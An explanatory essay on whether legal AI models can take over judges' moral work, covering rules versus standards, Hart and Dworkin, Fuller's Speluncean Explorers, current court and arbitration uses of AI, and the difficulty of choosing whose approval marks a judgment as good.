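# Moral judgement and the automation of judges: who decides whether a legal model has judged well?

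## What do judges do, and where does moral judgement come in?

Adjudicating a legal dispute means finding the facts, applying the law to them and giving reasons for the result. In most legal systems, a judge employed by the state does this. Researchers have tried to automate parts of the work since the late 1950s. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, who finds that language models now produce polished opinions that are often hard to distinguish from a judge's. A *legal model* is any AI system that predicts, drafts or makes legal decisions.

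A legal model would need more than knowledge of the law to take over from judges, because many cases require a judge to decide what is fair, reasonable or just. People who know the law equally well disagree about such questions, which also makes it hard to tell whether a model does the work well. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes that trying to improve judicial decisions with AI presupposes an ideal of good judging against which to measure the improvement. A *success criterion* is a standard by which a judgment or a legal model counts as good, and people dispute that standard when the question before the court is a moral one.

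### One dispute, from complaint to precedent

Suppose a van hits a cyclist on a wet road at dusk and breaks her hip. She wants compensation, so she goes to a lawyer, who turns her grievance into an allegation, an argument that the outcome she wants is the one most consistent with the law. Here the allegation is that the driver failed to take reasonable care. The driver's lawyer replies that the cyclist had no rear light. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) note in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, a position paper on AI and the common law, that most disputes settle at about this point, without a trial.

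If the parties do go to trial, the judge first has to find the facts. Each side presents its version, with documents and witnesses, and the judge decides which to believe. (In some common-law trials a jury does this instead. England uses juries in many criminal cases but few civil ones, while American civil trials have them more often.) Even at this stage, the judge has to assess whether witnesses are lying or guessing. In other cases the judge also has to decide what someone was thinking, such as what a defendant intended or foresaw. Suppose the judge finds that the van was doing 28 miles an hour where the limit was 30, and that the cyclist's light was working.

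The lawyers then argue over what the law requires and which earlier decisions resemble this case. The judge rules only on the allegations before her. She concludes that a careful driver would have slowed down on that road in that light, awards damages, and explains her reasons so that the driver can understand the decision and contest it.

He may appeal. The higher court will normally accept the facts as the trial judge found them and reconsider only the legal argument. If it upholds her decision and rules that keeping to the speed limit is not in itself enough to show reasonable care, the ruling becomes a *precedent*, an earlier decision that later courts must follow or give weight to. Lower courts will have to apply it in similar cases. Judges in common-law countries, such as England, the United States, Australia and India, therefore make law as they apply it. In civil-law countries, such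 as France, Germany and Japan, judges work mainly from codes enacted by a legislature, and past cases do not formally bind them. They still give earlier decisions some weight for consistency, so the difference between the two systems is smaller in practice.

The lawyers and the judge in this story have different jobs, and a model built for one would not necessarily suit the other. A lawyer's main duty is to the client. The cyclist's lawyer owes the public little beyond obeying the criminal law and the rules of the profession, and need not believe that the driver was careless. The judge works for the state, not a client, and owes the public a correct and fair decision.

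### Lawful and just

"Correct" and "fair" can come apart. Valvoda and colleagues separate the form of a legal system from its content, and under the heading of form they list four principles of the rule of law:

- **Consistency:** courts treat like cases alike, and a judge's private biases do not affect the result.
- **Access to justice:** people can get legal advice and a hearing without ruinous cost, delay or travel.
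- **Equality before the law:** nobody stands above the law, including the politicians and judges who make it.
- **Comprehensibility:** people can find the law, understand it and see why a court decided as it did.

*Substantive justice* is the moral quality of the law's content. A statute that punished every theft with death could meet all four principles and still be a bad law. The government might publish it in plain words, enforce it against rich and poor, hear every defendant promptly and apply it to its own ministers. Substantive justice is also harder to assess because, as Valvoda and colleagues note, reasonable people differ about what it demands, and what a society finds morally acceptable changes over time. One could check a legal model for consistency by giving it the same case twice, but no comparable check exists for whether its answer was just.

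How much of the moral question is left to the judge depends on how the lawmaker has written the law. A *rule* fixes the result once the facts are known. If the speed limit is 30 and the judge finds that a van was doing 34, its driver broke the limit. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive reasonably, requires the judge to evaluate how the person drove. Both involve weighing safety against convenience, but the legislature does this in advance for all drivers when it sets a rule, whereas a judge applying a standard does it afterwards for the driver in the case at hand.

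Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about the place of morality in judging. *Formalism* means deciding by the legal materials alone, even where the result seems unjust. *Legal realism* is the view that morality, policy and sympathy influence judges alongside legal rules. Suppose the cyclist was a nurse on her way to a night shift, and the driver is rude in court. Neither fact has any legal bearing on the claim. A formalist judge would ignore both, while a realist would expect them to influence the decision slightly in a close case, whether or not the written reasons mention them.

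Legal positivism and non-positivism are views about what law is, and one can hold either without taking a side on how judges behave. A *legal positivist* holds that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted and what courts accept as binding, and not on its moral merit. A *non-positivist* holds that moral judgement is part of working out what the law is. Positivists can agree that judges make moral judgements all the time, since a legislature may enact a law that directs them to.

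### Three places where moral judgement enters

Evaluative words are the most common of the three. To decide whether the van driver took "reasonable" care, the judge must consider not only his speed and the state of the road but also how much danger one person may impose on another to deliver a parcel on time, which cannot be measured. Family courts face a harder version of this problem when separated parents cannot agree where a child should live and the judge must apply the "best interests of the child". One parent may offer a settled home and the same school, while the other offers a move to a town where the child has many cousins, which is what the child wants. A judge who knew everything about both households would still have to weigh stability against family ties and the child's own wishes, which requires a view about what makes a childhood go well.

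A judge may also have discretion over the consequences of a finding. If the driver had been drinking and the state prosecuted him, the statute would typically set a maximum sentence and let the judge choose a sentence up to that limit. American federal judges must impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for purposes that include just punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation, which can support different sentences for the same offender. In a civil case, a judge who finds a factory's noise unlawful may be able to order the factory to stop the noise or to pay the neighbours, and the first order might lead to job losses in the town.

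Reshaping precedent affects the most people, because the result binds people who were not party to the case. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two in *Donoghue v Stevenson* that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. Much of the earlier case law supported the opposite conclusion. Lord Atkin drew openly on the commandment to love one's neighbour, and the modern law of negligence, which the injured cyclist relies on, grew out of that decision. Valvoda and colleagues give the more bitterly contested example of *Roe v Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 ruling on abortion, where the justices had to combine moral and political considerations with a technical reading of the Constitution. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022. In each case, the justices disagreed even though they had the same text and precedents before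 them.

Plenty of judging involves no moral judgement. If the parties disagree only about whether an invoice was paid, a judge who gets the facts right has little else to decide. Moral judgement plays a larger part in family, criminal and constitutional cases than in much commercial work, so the arguments for or against a legal model may differ from one court to the next.

### Models that predict, assist or decide

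A legal model could play three roles in the cyclist's case. It could *predict* the outcome, giving her lawyer an estimate of her chance of winning. It could *assist* the judge by finding precedents, summarising the witness statements or drafting the reasons. Or it could *decide* the case, so that its output binds the parties.

Predicting a court's decisions requires the least moral and legal reasoning. Valvoda and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Katz and colleagues, who forecast US Supreme Court outcomes with 70% accuracy, mainly from features such as the date, the judges' names and the lower court's result. Such a model contains no moral reasoning and hardly any law. Its prediction is correct if it matches the court's decision, even if that decision is wrong.

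Proposals for using models to make legal decisions differ in how much they leave to humans. In the most ambitious, a model would answer every legal question instantly, and there would be no need for courts or lawyers. A more moderate version keeps a few human policymakers, who would set goals such as cutting traffic accidents by 40%, and a model would write and apply the rules to achieve them. Other proposals would automate only the lowest courts and have human judges hear appeals, so that humans would still develop precedent.

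Practice in late 2026 is well short of that. Law firms already use prediction software to advise clients on whether to sue. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that runs private dispute resolution, offers a Resolution Simulator, which models how a neutral arbitrator might analyse a claim that has not yet been filed. Some American courts also use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Valvoda and colleagues write that automated judges already sentence people in the United States, but the case law they describe supports a weaker claim. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant objected that he could not examine the proprietary software behind his risk score. He lost, and courts have raised few objections to such tools, largely because an identifiable trial judge remains responsible for the sentence.

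Assistance is where most of the activity is. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. What the judges reported about their own work looks like this:

| Judges' own use of AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Have used at least one of the listed tools | just over 60% |
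| Use one weekly or daily | 22.4% |
| Use AI for legal research | 30.0% |
| Use AI to review documents | 15.5% |
| Use AI to inform decisions | 4.5% |
| Use AI to draft documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Use AI to make decisions | 1.8% |

The last figure represents two judges, and the survey did not establish what they meant by it. The figures are rough because the response rate was 22%, with only six replies from appeal judges, and judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to respond. The figures are also a year old. Judges probably under-report AI use in their own chambers, since several said they did not know whether their staff used it. One described a law clerk who asked an AI tool for a memo out of curiosity and found that ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

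Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that two judges issued filings with errors of this kind, including false quotations and misdescribed allegations, and blamed a clerk and an intern who had used AI. One of them, Judge Neals, then banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers. By contrast, *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reported in June that judges in California were testing an AI assistant, and that the parties would not know whether it was reviewing their case.

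By 4 December 2026, the law professor Lawrence Lessig was writing about "the rise of AI written judicial opinions" in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (Lessig, 2026). In an earlier post, excerpted in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026), he pointed out that important people constantly have others write for them, and that a culture that shames ordinary people for using AI ought to shame the powerful for using staff. Judges are an example, since clerks have long drafted opinions for them to revise and sign. The comparison makes an AI-drafted opinion seem somewhat less strange, but it helps only if the judge has really made the decision defended in the draft.

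The closest a major institution has come to using a model that decides cases is in arbitration, where the parties agree to submit their dispute to a private decision-maker. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Mayer Brown's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* (2025) describes it as the first tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards (arbitrators' decisions). The developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Both sides must opt in. The system summarises their submissions, and the parties check and correct the summary. It then analyses the key issues, takes feedback from a human arbitrator and drafts an award, which the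 human revises as needed and issues. The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less.

These disputes are a relatively easy place to start, because the arbitrator does not have to judge a witness's honesty in person and an award does not bind later courts as a precedent. Even so, the association reserves the moral part of the work for people. According to AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator*, only a human arbitrator can apply an "ethical lens" to a case. The parties see neither the system's analysis of the key issues nor its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the human changed.

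## Why can the judge's moral task not simply be written down?

Programmers like to start from a specification, a statement of what a system must do that is exact enough to test the system against. A speed limit is almost a specification already, but to specify a duty to drive reasonably, someone would have to define reasonable driving. Developers can build a language model without that definition, because a model trained on enough text will answer questions about reasonable driving even if nobody has defined "reasonable" for it. They still need a definition, or some substitute, to tell whether the answers are right.

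Developers write down value judgements even when they don't mean to. In *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren describe building a program that predicts US Supreme Court decisions from the parties' written arguments. They had to choose which features of an argument to measure, and picked analytic weight, authority, authenticity and emotional tone. They call this a "legislative decision" about which arguments ought to win, and admit that the Court perhaps should not consider these features at all. A developer can always specify something, but it is much harder to specify what judges are supposed to do.

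### Obstacles to a specification

Evaluative words are the most obvious obstacle. American courts decide whether someone was careless by asking what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) considers how to automate that test. Sheppard thinks the conventional view, that the test is hard to turn into code because it contains no steps to follow, overlooks how much freedom a vague test gives its interpreters. On one reading, reasonable conduct is average conduct. Another uses a formula from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand, under which a person who skips a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Other readings are based on the community's conventions, or directly on morality.

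The choice of reading can decide a case. The van hit the cyclist at 28 miles an hour on a wet road at dusk. If most drivers take that road at 28, the van driver passes the test of average conduct. But suppose that slowing to 20 would have taken him an extra minute, worth 30 pence, and would have cut the chance of a collision by one in 50,000. If a collision does £100,000 of harm, slowing down would have prevented £2 of harm on average, so he fails Hand's test. The formula is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to decide how much money a broken hip is worth.

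Sheppard expects people who want automation to favour formulaic readings like averageness, which few lawyers accept, because they are the cheapest to build. He argues that automation depends on technical progress, perceived benefits, and how far people will bend the law to accept a lower standard of performance. For example, a society willing to settle every dispute by spinning a wheel of fortune could have automated its courts years ago. He also predicted that better technology would make it possible to automate the mainstream readings. Language models have probably made this possible, since they can write a fluent application of any mainstream reading, but someone still has to choose which reading the model should apply.

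Precise rules can produce injustice in cases their authors never imagined. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889, a young man had poisoned his grandfather to secure his inheritance. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers. Most of the judges still refused to let him inherit, but two dissented, arguing that the legislature had fixed the conditions for changing a will and murder was not among them. A developer could add the missing exception, but would then have to decide whether it covers an heir who killed his grandfather by careless driving, or one who helped him to die at the grandfather's request. *Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) quotes the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that an ideal code would "supply in advance for every conceivable situation the just and fitting rule". Cardozo thought that the lack of such foresight harms us in countless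 ways.

A further obstacle is that sound principles conflict. The law professor Joshua Davis gives an example that involves a self-driving car. Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, supposes that its designers have told it to minimise the expected loss of life, which sounds uncontroversial. A drunk driver then veers into oncoming traffic, and the car has two options:

| | Drunk driver's chance of survival | Child's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
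|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the child | 5% | 55% | 0.6 |
| Protect the drunk driver | 95% | 5% | 1.0 |

The car protects the drunk driver and almost certainly kills a child crossing the street. Many people would think this is wrong, because the driver caused the danger. The designers could add culpability as a second aim, but they would then have to specify how much weight to give it relative to survival. Judges face the same difficulty when the aims of sentencing conflict.

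Finally, moral views change. The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In 1989 the Supreme Court held that this wording allowed states to execute people for murders committed at 16 or 17, and in 2005 it held that the same wording did not. A specification that matched the law in 1989 would have needed a procedure for updating itself that could distinguish moral improvement from a mere swing in opinion. Davis adds that if a machine learned from human rulings and then replaced the human judges, it would rely on older and older material, so its moral judgements would get worse.

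### What legal philosophers would have a developer build

Philosophers of law have argued for decades about what judges do when the law seems unclear. The best-known dispute is between H. L. A. Hart, a British legal positivist, and his American critic Ronald Dworkin. A machine judge built on Hart's theory would be quite different from one built on Dworkin's.

Hart's example, from 1958, was a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that existing law does not dictate an answer in such doubtful cases, so the judge has discretion and makes a little new law when she decides. A developer who followed Hart would build a system that decides the plain cases from the legal materials and flags the others. Hart's account of what law is does not settle how to decide the flagged cases, so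 the developer would need moral guidance from somewhere else, or a human. Davis sketches a court that relies on a human, in which a machine interprets the law and frames the moral question, and a judge answers it, much as juries answer narrow questions today.

Even the sorting can be hard. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked Hart about a working army truck that some local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but a judge has to consider the rule's purpose before deciding whether it applies.

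Dworkin denied that judges have this kind of discretion. He thought that even a hard case nearly always has a right answer, which the judge has a duty to find. In *Riggs*, he argued, the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong was already part of the law, although the statute on wills did not contain it. The judge should look for the interpretation that does best on two tests: *fit*, or how well it accounts for existing statutes and decisions, and *justification*, or how morally attractive it makes the law. Since no human could do this for a whole legal system, Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, with "superhuman intellectual power and patience".

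Davis borrows the name Hercules from Dworkin for his imaginary legal program. A model can read far more decisions than any judge, so it might assess fit very well. But to assess justification, it would need a moral theory, and someone would have to decide how much fit to sacrifice for a more attractive result. If two developers each built a Hercules, and one gave more weight to liberty and the other to equality, the two machines would sometimes disagree, and each would present its answer as the right one. Dworkin could fairly reply that a question can have a right answer that nobody can prove, as many questions about history do. That may be true, but it doesn't help a developer who has to find out which machine got it right.

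Natural lawyers, the oldest school of non-positivists, tie law to morality more closely. For Thomas Aquinas, law is an ordinance of reason for the common good, and a seriously unjust enactment lacks the full authority of law. A developer who agreed would have to let the machine refuse to apply such an enactment and give it a list of the injustices that trigger refusal. Gandall and colleagues see this as an opportunity and urge natural lawyers to write their principles into AI systems before people with other principles do.

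### Five judges and one statute

Fuller (1949) had already shown how far competent judges can diverge in *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a fictional case before the Supreme Court of Newgarth in the year 4300. A landslide traps five cave explorers, and ten workmen die trying to reach them. On the twentieth day the explorers learn by radio that rescue is at least ten days away. Doctors tell them that they will probably starve before then, but could survive by eating one of the group. Roger Whetmore, one of the explorers, asks whether they should draw lots, and no doctor, official or priest will answer.

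Whetmore proposes using his dice, then changes his mind before the throw and asks to wait another week. The others throw for him, and he does not object to the fairness of the throw. He loses, and they kill and eat him. After their rescue, a court sentences the four survivors to hang under a statute that reads: "Whoever shall willfully take the life of another shall be punished by death." They appeal to five judges, who all accept the same facts.

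Chief Justice Truepenny upholds the conviction because the statute has no exception that covers the case. He proposes that the judges ask the Chief Executive for clemency. A machine built on his opinion would apply the statute as written and leave mercy to a human official.

**Justice Foster** is appalled that justice should depend on one official's whim, and would acquit. He first argues that law presupposes that people can live together. That was impossible in the cave, so the men were in a "state of nature", governed by their own agreement. He also argues from the statute's purpose of deterrence. Courts have long excused killing in self-defence, although the statute contains no such exception, because the threat of punishment will not deter someone fighting for his life. It would not deter starving men either. A machine that judged like Foster would work out what a statute is for and depart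 from the wording where the purpose required it.

**Justice Tatting** disputes Foster's arguments. He asks whether the men passed outside the law when the rocks fell, when they grew hungry or when they made their agreement. If the agreement bound Whetmore, he would have been a murderer had he shot his attackers to save himself. Tatting finds the purpose argument little better, because criminal law also serves retribution and rehabilitation. Lawyers also explain self-defence another way, saying that a man who repels an attacker does not act "willfully", whereas the explorers plainly did. The court has also refused to excuse a starving man who stole a loaf of bread. Yet Tatting finds it absurd to hang men whom ten workmen died to save, so he withdraws from the case. A machine built on his opinion would set out the considerations on each side and return no decision, which is useful in an adviser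 but not in a court.

**Justice Keen** would grant the men a full pardon if he were the Chief Executive. As a judge, he thinks the only question is whether they willfully took a life, and he thinks they obviously did. He regards "purpose" as a device that lets judges rewrite statutes they dislike, and says he could write Foster's opinions if he knew only which result Foster wanted. A machine built on his view would apply the text without regard to right and wrong.

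**Justice Handy** finds the case easy. In a newspaper poll, about 90% of the public wanted the men to go free or receive a token punishment, and he thinks a government that loses touch with its people is in danger. He has also heard, through his wife's niece, that the Chief Executive will refuse clemency. He votes to acquit, using Foster's second argument to put the decision in legal form. A machine that judged as Handy does would predict what the public will accept. Fuller shows the risk through a case that Handy remembers with satisfaction. A crowd had broken the jaw of an unpopular minister of religion, and Handy threw out the man's claim for damages. People who could not stand the minister's views widely approved.

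With two votes on each side and one judge abstaining, the conviction stands, and the court orders the hangings.

The judges hardly disagree about whether the men deserve to die. Truepenny wants mercy for them, Keen would pardon them, and Handy estimates that "four-and-a-half" of the five judges share the public's view. They disagree mostly about what a judge is allowed to do about it. A developer who had settled the moral question about the explorers would therefore still need to choose one of these views of the judge's job before knowing what to build, and that choice is itself moral and political.

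Fuller designed the case to set rival philosophies against each other, so it does not show how often real judges split like this. Most cases are far easier. Suber (1998) added nine new opinions to the original five in *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, and people have since put the case to language models.

### Describing the law and taking guidance from it

Davis thinks that positivists and natural lawyers are each right about a different activity, a view he calls *legal dualism*. Describing the law, or predicting how others will interpret it, doesn't require any moral judgement about what the law should be. But someone who looks to the law for moral guidance often has to make such a judgement, because the legal materials usually leave several interpretations to choose from.

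Suppose the cyclist's lawyer asks a model whether the cyclist is likely to win. The model can report that courts find for the cyclist in about 70% of similar cases, and this prediction doesn't require a view about how carefully people ought to drive. The trial judge, however, has to decide what the driver owes. Davis points out that adopting the interpretation most judges would choose would also be a moral choice, and perhaps a bad one, since judges may share a prejudice or make the same mistake.

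A positivist might object that a judge who uses morality to choose between interpretations is making new law, not discovering existing law. This makes little difference to a developer, because the machine has to make the choice either way.

Davis's conclusion that humans should keep this part of the work also depends on the premise that machines cannot make substantive moral judgements. In 2018 he supported this premise partly by observing that AI had beaten the best human Go player but could not produce arguments that would persuade a moral philosopher. That evidence is now badly out of date. His later argument, that moral judgement requires a first-person point of view, does not depend on how well a machine argues. Legal dualism could be correct even if machines can make moral judgements, in which case it would specify when they need to do so.

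### The formalist reply

A formalist can answer that this is a problem only for people who want judges to moralise. People disagree deeply about morality, and a judge has no special authority to settle those disagreements. If she decides by her own conscience, the losing party could not have known the law in advance and may have no way to vote her out. The words of a statute are public, and if they lead to a bad result, voters can see who wrote them and demand a change. Keen adds that harsh decisions remind people of their responsibility for their own laws, and that a legislature forced to write its own rule on self-defence would have produced a clearer one than the courts did.

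If that is right, machines have obvious advantages. A model bound to the text would feel neither sympathy for a nurse on her way to work nor dislike of a rude driver, and it could give the same answer in every court. Judges would have no moral task, so nobody would need to specify one.

In the boldest version of this reply, *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025), Kieffaber imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI whether something they plan to do is legal, and its answer binds it if the case later comes to court. Precedent disappears, along with judges and nearly all lawyers. When people dislike a result, they ask the legislature to amend the statute.

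Kieffaber's article does not call for this system to be built, and he writes that "I've never argued that Judge.AI is good". His claim is conditional and concerns *textualists*, formalists who hold that judges should follow the meaning of the enacted words. He argues that the other reasons for textualism, such as democracy and legitimacy, come down to predictability. A single machine that answers questions in advance would be more predictable than any group of human judges. A textualist who rejects such a machine must therefore care about something else, probably justice, and is only a "textualist until" the text becomes too hard to bear.

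Kieffaber concedes that judges who adjust the law case by case may well make better law than his system, Judge.AI, would. He accepts that it would give a hungry man five years for stealing bread if the statute required it. It would also apply a law ordering mass murder, whereas the late Justice Antonin Scalia, the most influential American textualist, said that he would have resigned as a judge in Nazi Germany. Kieffaber also doubts that AI could reliably tell whether a witness is lying, and would consider leaving the facts to a jury.

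The argument's weak point is its claim that textualists value only predictability. Kieffaber argues that democracy cannot be valuable for promoting freedom or morality, since a majority can vote for anything. But that shows only that democracy may produce bad laws. A textualist can still think that elected legislators have a better right than judges to make the moral choices, even if their laws are hard to predict. Such a textualist could reject Judge.AI for reasons unrelated to the justice of its decisions, for instance because whoever maintains it would hold too much power.

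Lucy objects to machine judges on different grounds, arguing that the case for them relies on claims about legal certainty and determinacy that no mainstream account of judging in hard cases accepts. He concludes that their supporters are in fact proposing to replace adjudication. This would not trouble Kieffaber, who says openly that he is describing a new form of government.

Even Keen, the strictest judge on Fuller's court, applies a self-defence exception that earlier judges read into the law. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024) points out that nobody could extract this exception from the plain meaning of the statute, yet Keen accepts it and refuses only to extend it.

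Statutes that use moral terms are a harder test for formalism, though formalists have a few ways to respond. If a law directs the court to act in a child's best interests, or forbids cruel punishments, a judge who follows the text has to evaluate what is best for the child or whether a punishment is cruel.

Some would read "cruel" historically, asking what people at the time of enactment counted as cruel. This turns a moral question into a factual one, which a machine might answer well. However, the first US Congress punished theft with public whipping, so this reading has consequences that many people would reject. The constitutional text does not settle whether "cruel" means what is cruel or what people in 1791 thought was cruel, so the formalist needs an argument from outside the text for choosing the second meaning. Kieffaber also expects that historical evidence will not settle some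 cases.

Kieffaber's own answer is that the machine could flip a coin when a word has no objective meaning. The result would still be predictable, as long as the machine announced it beforehand and stuck to it. But separated parents might then learn from Judge.AI that their daughter will live with her father because the coin came up heads. They could plan around the decision, but the statute requires the court to consider the child's best interests, and the coin has no connection with them. The machine would be predictable but would have failed to apply the text, which is a serious problem for Kieffaber because his argument depends on textualism and predictability leading to the same result.

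He would blame the legislature. He considers the ban on cruel and unusual punishments and Hart's rule against vehicles in the park badly written laws, and wants courts to enforce such laws literally until lawmakers are embarrassed into fixing them. The legislature could replace "best interests" with a rule that a child lives with whichever parent did most of the daily care before the separation. A machine could easily apply that rule once it had the facts. But eventually that parent, in some case, would have started drinking heavily since the separation, and the legislature would have to write an exception, which would come too late to help that child.

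## Whose approval makes a judgment a good one?

When a legal model decides which parent a child should live with, somebody has to say whether it decided well. The parents will have opinions about that, and so may the politicians who passed the statute, the professors who teach it and the neighbours. Valvoda and colleagues build an argument against automating judges on the disagreements among such people. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

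1. Many cases raise moral questions, and a judge owes the public a morally correct answer.
2. To succeed by that measure, a judgment must persuade a wide range of groups, including litigants, politicians, academic commentators and the general public.
3. Because moral questions are controversial, these groups are likely to diverge.
4. How much weight each group deserves is also open to dispute.
5. It is therefore extremely difficult to tell whether a model makes morally good decisions.

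The second step is the easiest to doubt, because it moves from what is correct to what persuades people. In 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage, when most Americans disapproved of such marriages. Anyone grading the judgment by public approval that year would have marked it down, though nearly everyone would approve of it now. It seems much more plausible that the public was wrong in 1967 than that the judgment became good later.

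Valvoda and colleagues could accept this and say that approval is only evidence of a good judgment, but that nobody has better evidence. The second step would then be a claim about measurement, and the rest of the argument would still hold. They recognise that it takes a long time to see whether a judge's reasoning has changed the law for better or worse. A court that has to decide this year whether to install a model can't wait for that evidence.

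### The lawyer's easier test

A lawyer, by contrast, only has to persuade the judge. Her clients can count her wins, take their business elsewhere if she keeps losing, and sue her for malpractice. Litigants usually can't choose their judge, so no market shows which judges serve people well. Valvoda and colleagues conclude that lawyers would be easier to automate than judges, and they urge researchers to work on automating lawyers instead.

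Winning is an imperfect test of a lawyer, since a good lawyer with a hopeless case will usually lose. Experts also struggle to predict which argument will work. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of AI-written arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same dispute, and picked the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Still, the judge's ruling eventually shows who won, while no later event shows in the same way whether the ruling was just.

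### What the audiences want

Litigants want to win, but the cyclist and the van driver cannot both do so. The most a judge can hope is that the loser will admit she listened and gave reasons. Politicians want courts to carry out the policies they have enacted. Academic commentators mostly study the reasoning and ask whether it fits the precedents and will work in the next case.

Most people never read the reasoning, so they judge the result, if they hear of it at all. In a July survey of 1,076 American adults (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026), 37% had heard nothing about the Supreme Court's June ruling that lets presidents remove the heads of independent agencies, even though it overturned a precedent from 1935.

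*Roe v. Wade* shows how far these standards can diverge. Seven of the nine justices held that the Constitution protects a woman's right to an abortion. John Hart Ely, a law professor, wrote one of the best-known attacks on the decision. He said that as a legislator he would have voted for a very similar rule, but he dismissed the opinion as "not constitutional law". Many voters who supported *Roe*, by contrast, had presumably never read any of the opinion.

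In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, decided in June 2022, the Court upheld a Mississippi ban on most abortions after 15 weeks and, by five votes to four, overruled *Roe*. The Marquette Law School Poll (2022) found the month before that 69% of adults with an opinion opposed overturning *Roe*, but they were evenly divided on the 15-week ban. Chief Justice Roberts wanted to uphold the ban without overruling *Roe* entirely. His position was probably the closest to public opinion, but no other justice joined it. Just after the ruling, a majority disapproved of it in a CBS News poll reported by Fortune (2022). Many state politicians were delighted, and 13 states now ban abortion with few exceptions.

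Public approval is also hard to establish. Rasmussen Reports' *Fewer Now Agree with SCOTUS Abortion Ruling* found that 46% of likely voters approved of the overruling in 2025 and 49% disapproved, whereas 52% had approved two years earlier. The wording of a question can matter as much as the passage of time. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that 36% of Republicans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. Gallup, which also offered the option "legal in only a few circumstances", put the figure at 15% in May.

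A ruling can change the public opinion that someone might use to evaluate it. Hogenboom-Jones, in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, reports that for the 25 years before 2022, Gallup found majorities who wanted abortion to be legal in few or no circumstances. Support for abortion rights rose as soon as a draft of *Dobbs*, which restricted those rights, leaked. Opinion has been split almost evenly for most of the time since.

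Each audience is also divided. In Marquette's July 2026 survey, 51% favoured a ruling that allowed restrictions on asylum seekers, but support was 81% among Republicans and 22% among Democrats. An average public rating of five out of ten could mean that everybody finds a judgment mediocre, or that half the country loves it and the other half hates it.

These are among the most contentious cases that courts hear, and a dispute over an unpaid invoice would divide people much less. Even so, majorities favoured 11 of the 13 prominent rulings in the survey, and a ruling that limits police access to phone location data had majority support in every partisan group. Yet 53% of the same respondents disapproved of how the Court was doing its job, and 58% thought the justices were motivated mainly by politics. Anyone who measures success by public approval therefore has to choose whether to measure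 approval of the judgments or of the judges.

### Weighing the audiences

In this hypothetical example, a court system is choosing between two legal models. Each audience has read a sample of the models' judgments and scored them out of ten. The last three columns show the average scores under different weights, which are listed in the same order as the audiences.

| | Litigants | Politicians | Commentators | Public | Equal weights | 40/10/30/20% | 20/30/10/40% |
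|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Model B | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

With equal weights the models tie. Someone who thinks courts exist mainly to settle the dispute in front of them might choose the 40/10/30/20 weights, which put model A well ahead with 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.7. Someone who sees judging as an exercise of public power might prefer 20/30/10/40, which puts model B ahead by a similar margin. The scores are the same under all three sets of weights, so further testing of the models would not settle which one judges better.

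People don't have to agree on exact weights, however. With these scores, model A wins whenever litigants and commentators together carry more than about 57% of the weight, and model B wins whenever they carry less than 40%. Between those figures, the result depends on how the remaining weight is divided between politicians and the public. A third model that scored 4, 3, 4 and 4 would lose to model A under any weights, so a court system could safely reject it without resolving whose opinion counts. The argument of Valvoda and colleagues is therefore strongest when some people rate each model highly, and much weaker when everyone rates one of the models poorly.

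The averages also assume that an eight from litigants means the same as an eight from the public, which is doubtful. The court system could avoid that assumption by asking each audience only to rank the models. But rankings create a problem of their own. Suppose that politicians lose their vote, because courts should be independent of them, and that a new model C enters the contest:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
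|---|---|---|---|
| Litigants | A | B | C |
| Commentators | C | A | B |
| Public | B | C | A |

Litigants and commentators prefer model A to model B, litigants and the public prefer B to C, and commentators and the public prefer C to A. So whichever model the court system installs, two of the three audiences would prefer the same alternative. If a committee votes between two models and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the official who sets the order of the votes in effect chooses the model.

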